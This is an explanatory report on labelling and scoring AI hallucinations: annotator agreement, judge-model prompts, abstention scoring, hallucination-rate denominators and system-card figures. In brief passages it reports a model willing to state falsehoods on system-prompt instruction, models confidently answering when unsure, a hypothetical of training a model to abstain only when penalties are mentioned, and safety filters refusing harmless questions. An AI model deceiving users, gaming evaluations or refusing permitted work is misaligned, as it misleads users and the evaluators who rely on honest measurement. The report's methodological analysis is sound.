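A person or a program has to apply rules like HalluScore's to label an output. Researchers mostly use human annotators, judge models, entailment models, or overlap scores with a cut-off, and these methods can label the same answer differently.

### Four ways to label an answer

In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, one question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This reply is correct, but some labellers would not accept it.

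A human annotator can look up the detail about Victoria and accept it. A judge model receives the question, the reference, the answer and a definition of hallucination, and returns 1 for a hallucination or 0 for none. Its label depends on the definition and how the model interprets it.

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text, the premise, establishes another, the hypothesis. Valjakka and colleagues used the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and counted the answer as a hallucination if the probability was below 0.5. The word "Melbourne" does not establish that the city is a state capital, so a strict entailment model should reject the reply.

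The reply would also fail at the usual cut-offs for an overlap score such as ROUGE-L. It has 19 words and shares one of them with the reference, which gives a precision of 1/19, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.1.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give three cases in which overlap misleads. The scores below follow from the ROUGE-L formula:

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label at a cut-off of 0.3 |
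|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | A 12-word sentence with the author's name and 1813 | 0.15 | Hallucination |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Hallucination |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.5 | No hallucination |

All three labels are wrong. The most common error was the first, in which a correct answer scores badly because it is longer than the reference.

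### Spans, sentences and whole answers

Annotators can label a span of words, a sentence or a whole answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes HalluTruthQA, a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers with labelled spans. When a model wrongly called the tenth day of the Islamic month of Dhu al-Hijja the Day of Arafah, the annotators marked those words and explained that the right name is the Day of Sacrifice. Chen and colleagues had annotators label each sentence in TRIVIA+, their benchmark of answers based on long documents. Valjakka and colleagues labelled whole answers, so "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as a hallucination even if the question asks only for the capital of France.

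The same text gets a higher hallucination rate when whole answers are labelled instead of single sentences. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing a hallucination, a ten-sentence answer has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of containing at least one. The same model would therefore have a rate of 5% on a benchmark that counts sentences and about 40% on one that counts answers.

### Merging the votes

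When several people label the same text, researchers need a rule for combining their judgements. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets of news summaries that use different rules. For SummEval, three experts scored each summary's consistency with its article from 1 to 5, and a summary passes only if all three gave it a 5. For QAGS-C, three experts labelled each sentence. A sentence passes if at least two of the three approved it, and a summary passes only if all its sentences do.

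Suppose three annotators independently check one-sentence summaries, and each wrongly flags 10% of the good ones and notices 60% of the hallucinations. Under the unanimous rule, where a summary passes only if all three approve it, 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the good summaries fail, and the annotators catch 94% of the hallucinations. Under the majority rule, about 3% of the good summaries fail, and the annotators catch 65% of the hallucinations.

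For about a third of TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues had two annotators label each sentence. If the two disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four votes matched, another two did. The researchers then used the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of votes, to remove several weak annotators. Three people labelled each remaining sample. The majority vote set each sentence's label, and the strictest of those labels became the answer's label.

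After training, the annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their errors had been independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time. The shortfall suggests that they made some of the same mistakes, which extra votes cannot correct.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that two labellers label the same way. This can be high by chance, especially if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

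κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label.

Suppose Ann and Ben label two sets of 100 answers:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "hallucination" | 40 | 0 |
| Both choose "no hallucination" | 40 | 80 |
| Only Ann chooses "hallucination" | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben chooses "hallucination" | 10 | 10 |
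| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In set 1, each labeller flags half of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In set 2, each labeller flags ten answers, with no overlap. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so they agree slightly less often than they would by chance, even though raw agreement is 80% in both sets.

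A labeller that flags too many answers as hallucinations can have the same kappa as one that flags too few, so researchers also need to count wrongly flagged answers and missed hallucinations separately.

### The same judge under two definitions

Valjakka and colleagues used kappa to compare automatic labels with human ones. They took roughly equal numbers of questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA, 300 in total. Three small open models answered each question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness, and another independently labelled 300 of them. The two annotators agreed on 271 of those 300, or 90%. With chance agreement of about 50%, kappa was 0.81.

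Seven judge models then labelled the 900 answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt told the judge to flag any claim that the reference does not support, and not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt told it to flag only contradictions and false specific details. These were the kappas between each judge and the main annotator, with a range for the three models that wrote the answers:

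| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.02 was for answers by Mistral-7B. The annotator found hallucinations in 153 of the 300 answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 and 144 of the other 147. It agreed with the annotator on 52% of the answers, but a judge that flags 99% of them would agree on 51% by chance. Under the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinations.

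Claude Opus 4.7 changed little because it had already accepted most true additions under the faithfulness prompt. The prompt's instruction was to flag unsupported claims, and GPT-5.4 may have followed it more closely. The study's annotators did not label the answers for faithfulness, so the data don't show which model judged it better.

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a series of yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer. To separate the effect of the definition from that of the format, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each prompt. Kappa was 0.41 and 0.31 with the two faithfulness prompts, and 0.71 and 0.74 with the two factual-correctness prompts. The definition therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

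Even with the better definition in the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B, the weakest judge, missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers. It could apply the definition to simple cases, since it had passed a test of six, including a correct answer with a true addition. But the prompt supplies no evidence about added details, so a judge without the relevant information has little basis for deciding whether they are true.

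### Entailment models and overlap scores

The strict entailment model had a kappa of only 0.03 to 0.05 against the human labels. For each language model, it wrongly flagged 138 to 175 answers as hallucinations and missed at most three, so over 98% of its errors were false positives. The researchers then chose a probability cut-off of 0.01, the lowest they tried above zero, because it best matched the human labels, but kappa still reached only 0.22 to 0.40.

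ROUGE-L's errors were mostly missed hallucinations. With the best cut-off for each model's answers, its kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.48. On Mistral-7B's answers, it missed 83 hallucinations and wrongly flagged six answers. BERTScore had similar kappas, but its errors were more evenly split between missed hallucinations and wrongly flagged answers.

The cut-off determines whether ROUGE-L under-labels hallucinations or rejects correct answers, as it did in the *Pride and Prejudice* example. Correct answers in the study were often much longer than the references, so the best cut-offs were only 0.03 to 0.07. A cut-off that low accepts long correct answers, but also wrong answers that share a few words with the reference. At the common cut-off of 0.3, ROUGE-L rejects most long answers, right or wrong.

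### Removing the extra detail

If faithfulness prompts penalise true additions, removing the additions should reduce false alarms. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had found free of hallucinations and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to its core. The model was allowed only to delete words, not to add, change or reorder them. For example, an answer about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel kept the title, *The Catcher in the Rye*, and lost its description of the plot. People checked the shortened answers and excluded two that had lost or changed the core answer. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

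GPT-5-mini then labelled both versions under the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the 138 originals (53%) and 32 of the shortened answers (23%). The label changed from "hallucination" to "no hallucination" in 45 cases and the other way in four. Added detail therefore caused many, but not all, of the false alarms.

### Limits of the study

The main results assume that one annotator's labels are correct, although the second annotator disagreed with about one in ten of them. Annotators could consult outside sources, but the researchers did not record how often they did. All the questions were in English and had short reference answers.

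A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, mostly on TruthfulQA. GPT-5.4's kappa under the factual-correctness prompt was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on the cut-off ones. Length seems to explain much of this difference. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Longer answers contain more claims to check, so agreement may be lower than these kappas on the multi-paragraph replies that chatbots often write.

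### When models dispute the human label

Human labels can also be wrong. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check every summary in SummEval and QAGS-C. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and copied the first unsupported phrase it found, or wrote "none". Both models' verdicts matched the dataset label for about 83% of the summaries in QAGS-C and 85% in SummEval. Two people then re-judged all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval.

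When both models disagreed with the dataset, the adjudicators usually sided with the models:

| Dispute | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the models found a hallucination | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Only the dataset label reported one | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Total decided in the models' favour | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

These results suggest that the original experts missed some hallucinations, but the design favoured the models. Both adjudicators had co-written the study, and they saw the models' reasons and the phrases the models had copied out. The phrases could have helped them find real errors, but confident explanations could also have persuaded them to accept doubtful ones. Nobody re-judged the summaries without this help, so we can't separate the two effects.

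The tie-breaking rule also helped the models. When the adjudicators could not agree, the researchers took a majority vote among the dataset label, the two models and the two adjudicators. If the models agreed with each other, their label always won by three votes to two.

The models' measured accuracy rose under the new labels. On QAGS-C, Gemini went from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini from 86.0% to 90.2%. But the adjudicators did not re-examine summaries where both models agreed with the dataset's original label, so if that label was wrong, the models' answers still count as correct. On SummEval, only the first 100 disputed summaries were re-judged, and the figures are based on the assumption that the other 142 would have turned out similarly.

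### How narrow guidelines raise agreement

Two people labelled the answers of 17 models for HalluScore and agreed almost perfectly. Alansari and colleagues report kappas of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. On TRIVIA+, three annotators reached only 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure of agreement for more than two labellers.

Much of the difference probably comes from the task. HalluScore's annotators had a verified answer and supporting evidence for each question. One question asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model replied "In the year 1945". He did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. The verified answer lets annotators see that the reply accepts a false premise, and the dataset labels it a hallucination. Without that answer, one annotator might accept the year while another objects to the university.

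HalluScore also removes a common source of dispute by exempting wrong answers that express doubt, so annotators don't have to decide whether a hedged error is misleading enough to count as a hallucination.

TRIVIA+ requires finer judgements about much longer texts. In one example from its guidelines, an article quotes Pete Docter on a fifth *Toy Story* film, and the answer calls him Pixar's chief creative officer. The right label is "not mentioned", because the article does not give his job title. An annotator who already knows his job could easily mark the sentence as supported.

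More detailed labels also lower agreement. On HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its detailed type.

High agreement shows that annotators applied a rule consistently, but not that the rule measures the right thing. Two people who flagged every answer longer than 20 words would have a kappa close to 1, but their labels would not measure accuracy.

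### How the labels change a detector's score

Researchers use these labels to measure how well hallucination detectors work, so errors in the labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Janiak and colleagues tested the same detectors on the same answers with two sets of labels. One came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3, and the other from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. These were the AUROC scores for Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches:

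| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 93.4% | 63.4% |
| Perplexity | 85.2% | 58.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 83.6% | 72.9% |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting the tokens in an answer beat both perplexity and semantic entropy. With judge labels, semantic entropy did best, but length still beat perplexity. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but they divided the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

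ROUGE-L labels long answers as incorrect, which raises the scores of detectors based on length. Mistral answered 7.8% of the questions correctly according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge. When the prompt included examples of short answers, the gap narrowed, with figures of 20.9% and 35.8%. In another test, repeating the content of Mistral's answers four times raised the measured AUROC from 85.2% to 96.4%, although repetition does not change whether an answer is true.

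The choice of labels did not always matter this much. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity and semantic entropy scored about one point higher with the judge's labels, averaged across three datasets. The largest drops were for Mistral, which often gave long answers despite instructions to be brief.

Janiak and colleagues also had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers chose many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures probably exaggerate how badly ROUGE-L does on ordinary answers. People accepted about a quarter of the answers the judge flagged. The judge also counted refusals as hallucinations, which the annotators in the Valjakka study did not.

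### When the judge and the detector share mistakes

Labels from a judge model can inflate the scores of detectors that are also judge models. On TRIVIA+, a judge's labels matched human labels only 74.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues used both sets of labels to score several detectors on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A judge model with a few worked examples in its prompt scored 0.69 against the human labels but 0.93 against the judge's. A small model fine-tuned on human labels scored 0.66 against the human labels and 0.71 against the judge's. The prompted detector probably gained more because it made many of the same mistakes as the judge.

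The way researchers obtain the hallucinations can inflate scores too. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers another model had written on request. It scored 0.996 there, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on TRIVIA+ and another benchmark with naturally occurring hallucinations. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on answers from 12 open models and found that simple text similarity could score almost perfectly on some widely used benchmarks because of how they were built. Under controlled conditions, most established methods did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on the models' internal activations.

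Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against a small set of human labels that use the intended definition. Even with 300 doubly labelled answers, their 95% confidence interval for the human kappa still ran from 0.73 to 0.88. A few dozen answers might reveal a judge that flags nearly everything, but would not reliably distinguish between two good judges.

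## How scores treat wrong answers and refusals

For short factual questions, labellers usually mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last label covers abstentions such as "I don't know". Researchers then combine the labels into an overall score. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above a wrong answer. Most popular benchmarks instead give wrong answers and abstentions the same score.

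### Why guessing never loses

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, guessing never does worse on average than abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, slightly raises expected accuracy. Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0, because some possible answer must have a chance of being right.

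Suppose two models correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. One declines to answer the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. The model that guesses has the higher accuracy, 64% compared with 60%, even though it gave 36 false answers and the other model gave none.

Two OpenAI models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, the company's set of 4,326 short factual questions:

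| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, with 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the table therefore came from declining to guess, not from knowing less.

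Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that could give any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses judge models to grade replies to real user messages on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, a model fails whether it submits a faulty fix or admits that it could not find a fix.

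Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist after pre-training, since a method that makes a model more cautious tends to lower its accuracy.

Some benchmarks also report calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A low calibration error does not mean that a model gives few wrong answers. A model that got every question wrong but gave each answer 0% confidence would have no calibration error, while one that got every question right with 0% confidence would have the largest possible calibration error.

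### Setting a price for errors

An alternative is to give an abstention part of the credit for a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues use these scores:

- 1 for a correct answer
- t for an abstention
- 0 for an error

Answering has an expected score of p, so a model should answer if p is greater than t and abstain if p is smaller. The threshold t is therefore the confidence the developer requires before the model answers.

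Exams more often use negative marking, in which an abstention scores 0 and an error loses L points. The two systems are equivalent. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t leaves a correct answer at 1, moves an abstention to 0 and moves an error to −t/(1 − t). The matching penalty is therefore

L = t/(1 − t).

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and t is 0.75, so that L is 3. Answering has an expected penalty score of 1(0.6) − 3(0.4) = −0.6, compared with 0 for abstaining, so the model should abstain. The original scores lead to the same choice, because 0.6 is less than 0.75. These are the results for the same model at four thresholds:

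| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected penalty score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

With a threshold of 0, the score is ordinary accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty version is the net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

Even a small reward for abstaining can change which model scores higher. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns t points, then on the SimpleQA figures GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 + 63.2t points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 20.6 + 2.6t. GPT-5-mini is ahead whenever t is above about 0.08.

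### Stating the rule in the prompt

Researchers have long penalized errors, but they usually apply the penalties after the model has answered. A model cannot adjust its answers to a penalty it has not been given. Kalai and colleagues propose using an open rubric, which includes the scoring rule in each question, instead of a closed rubric, which leaves it out.

An experiment in February 2026 tested whether open rubrics would make a method that reduces hallucinations look like an improvement. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the SimpleQA questions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The method is a consistency check. A model answers the question twice, then receives both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

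In one set of runs, the models received only the question. In the others, the prompt also stated the reward for abstaining, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In this table, each cell gives the score without the consistency check, then with it. The penalty columns use L = 1:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty score, rule not stated | Penalty score, rule stated |
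|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models (the first column of scores), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it removed many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, accuracy minus the penalty score equals the share of wrong answers. The check cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5.

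With the rule in the prompt, the check improved the scores of all four models at every threshold. However, the check was different at a threshold of 0. The prompt there told the models never to abstain, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers. The accuracy gains of one or two points at that threshold therefore show that choosing between two answers helps a little, not that abstaining can improve accuracy.

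The penalty also reversed the conclusion about the check even when the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, as the third column of scores shows. Stating the rule also let the models adapt to it. Grok 4's penalty score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt said that guessing carried no penalty.

### Objections to penalties and stated rules

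No single value of t suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Even for the lift, overstating the limit is more dangerous than understating it, but the scoring rule gives every error the same penalty. An open rubric discloses the chosen t but doesn't show that it is the right one. Reporting scores at several thresholds helps because readers can use the one closest to their own needs.

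Models also follow the stated rule imperfectly. With one exception, they abstained more often each time the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative penalty scores without the check, worse than the zero they would have scored by saying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, so the models were answering when they should have abstained.

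Another objection is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use in this respect. In their results, GPT-5 scored 0.18 with the rule in the prompt and 0.05 without it. A developer could train a model to abstain whenever a prompt mentions penalties without changing how it guesses in everyday use. Testing the model with and without the rule would reveal this.

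The three labels also don't cover hedged or partial answers. If a user asks for Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" is true and more useful than "I don't know", but less useful than the date. A grader still has to give "sometime in autumn" one of the three labels. Kalai and colleagues would like future evaluations to handle wording such as "I would guess".

The consistency check requires two answers and a comparison instead of one answer, and the scores don't account for this extra work. Like other agreement checks, it also misses errors that the model repeats in both answers. These are weaknesses of the check, which is only an example, and a better method could benefit from the same scoring rule.

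### What a hallucination rate is a percentage of

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and researchers choose different denominators. The choice matters a great deal on AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer without searching the web. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

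In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest so far, and a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures can't both be shares of all the answers, since they add up to 143%. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains them:

hallucination rate = incorrect/(incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

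The denominator leaves out every correct answer. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and 86% of those failures were wrong answers, which is about 37% of all questions. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got about 57 right and 37 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other six. That is about two wrong answers for every three right ones, not the three for every two that dividing 86 by 57 would suggest.

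The same labels can produce at least three rates. This table applies them to GPT-5.5 and to the two models tested on SimpleQA:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini, SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 21% | 37% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 97% | 25% | 86% |
| Questions answered either right or wrong | 79% | 57% | 39% |

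GPT-5-mini looks better than GPT-5.5 in the first two rows and worse in the third. The questions differ, so the table cannot show which model is more reliable, but it does show that changing the denominator could easily reverse a ranking.

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is the chance that a user with similar questions receives a false answer. The share of wrong answers among only the questions it answers shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. Because this second rate ignores refusals, a retrained model in the study by Amatya and colleagues was able to improve on it while giving fewer correct answers.

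The rate that Artificial Analysis uses imperfectly measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, because it sorts questions by the result and not by what the model knew. Its denominator excludes lucky guesses about unfamiliar subjects, which count as correct, but includes mistakes about things in the training data. The rate therefore does not fully support the description of GPT-5.5 on the website Live in the Future as wrong "nearly nine times out of ten" when it goes beyond its training data.

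A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on the original version of the test, 1%. The rate therefore needs to appear alongside accuracy or a net score.

### The newest scores

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new version because its questions are harder, so the new scores are not comparable with GPT-5.5's.

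Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Which of these two models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With the net score's penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of 9, it would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate means that it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions, so it would lose at most about 36 points and would score higher than Fable 5.2 if it answered even a tenth of the questions correctly. However, neither model was told of such a penalty, and Fable 5.2 might have abstained more often if it had been.

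Earlier Claude models show that a rising hallucination rate need not change the net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the original questions. The share of wrong answers and the net score in this table follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rate:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
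| Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

The hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the model gave only 1.8 more wrong answers and 1.8 more correct answers per 100 questions. The rate rose so much partly because its denominator shrank. Similarly, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

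The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no new errors, because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and answers the other nine only partially or not at all. If it learned the answer to one of those nine, it would still have 12 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%).

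This means that replacing "I don't know" with a correct answer can slightly lower a model's score on the company's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of failures that are not hallucinations a weight of 5%. Fable 5.2 gets about 10 × 0.79 + 5 × 9/21 = 10.04 points from these. After learning the extra answer, it would get 10 × 0.80 + 5 × 8/20 = 10.00. Using the net score instead would avoid this, because a correct answer always raises the net score.

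### What system cards report

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the model on three sets of factual questions, without web search, and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main figure was a net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones.

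Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score. Fable 5.1 differed from Fable 5 in a similar way. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

A net score cannot detect every kind of false statement described in these cards. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts telling it to state something false, if it judged the harm to be low. The model can give the right answer in such cases, so a test of whether it admits ignorance would miss these false statements.

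OpenAI has reported rates for individual claims and for whole responses, on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives these figures from the card for GPT-5.2:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

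GPT-5.2 improves on GPT-5.1 by 47% measured per claim and by 34% measured per response. Neither figure is comparable with the 86% for GPT-5.5, which comes from difficult questions and excludes all correct answers.

Web access also changes hallucination rates. OpenAI reported a rate of 3.7% for GPT-5 Thinking on the FActScore biography prompts without browsing, and 1.0% with browsing. A test without browsing is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant with a search tool makes factual errors.

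### Refusals for safety reasons

A model may decline a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer, or because the developer's safety rules forbid answering. Scoring rules for abstention assume the first reason. If a safety filter blocks a harmless biology question, it makes little sense to give the model credit for indicating a lack of knowledge.

Evaluators faced this problem with Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's system has another model, Opus 4.8, answer some of the requests it flags as risky. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened with 9% of the questions on AA-Omniscience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two ways of scoring such cases. Artificial Analysis included the replacement answers in its results, so its scores for Fable 5 partly measure Opus 4.8. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores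 that included the replacement answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Scores that include the replacement answers better reflect what a customer receives, while leaving those answers out gives a better measure of what Fable 5 can do within its safety rules. But counting every refusal as a failure, like accuracy, has the drawback of treating a refusal as no better than a wrong answer.

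## Combining the criteria into one verdict

Testing a reply on all four criteria gives four results, but a developer often needs one decision, such as whether to send the reply. Suppose a hotel gives refunds to guests who cancel at least 48 hours before arrival, and a guest asks the hotel's chat assistant how late they can cancel.

### Five replies to one question

The developer's hard constraint is that every statement must agree with the hotel's records. The desired behaviour is a polite tone, the only relevant topic is cancelling a booking, and the good samples are past replies by the hotel's staff. The assistant might reply in any of these ways:

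- **Correct:** You can cancel for a refund until 48 hours before arrival.
- **Wrong deadline:** You can cancel for a refund until 24 hours before arrival.
- **Rude:** Until 48 hours before arrival. Try reading your booking next time.
- **Pool:** Our pool is open from 7 am to 9 pm. (This is true.)
- **Garbled:** Refund you cancel get until 48 hour before arrive.

| Reply | Compliance | Desirability | Relevancy | Plausibility |
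|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong deadline | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rude | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pool | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Garbled | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Each faulty reply fails a different criterion and passes the other three, so dropping any criterion would let one of them through.

The results depend on how the developer sorts the rules. If the desired behaviour includes writing clearly, the garbled reply fails desirability as well as plausibility. If it includes answering the question, the pool reply fails desirability too. The results also depend on the cut-off for politeness, since a curt "48 hours before" might pass at a budget hotel but fail at a luxury one.

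### Does a hallucination have to look plausible?

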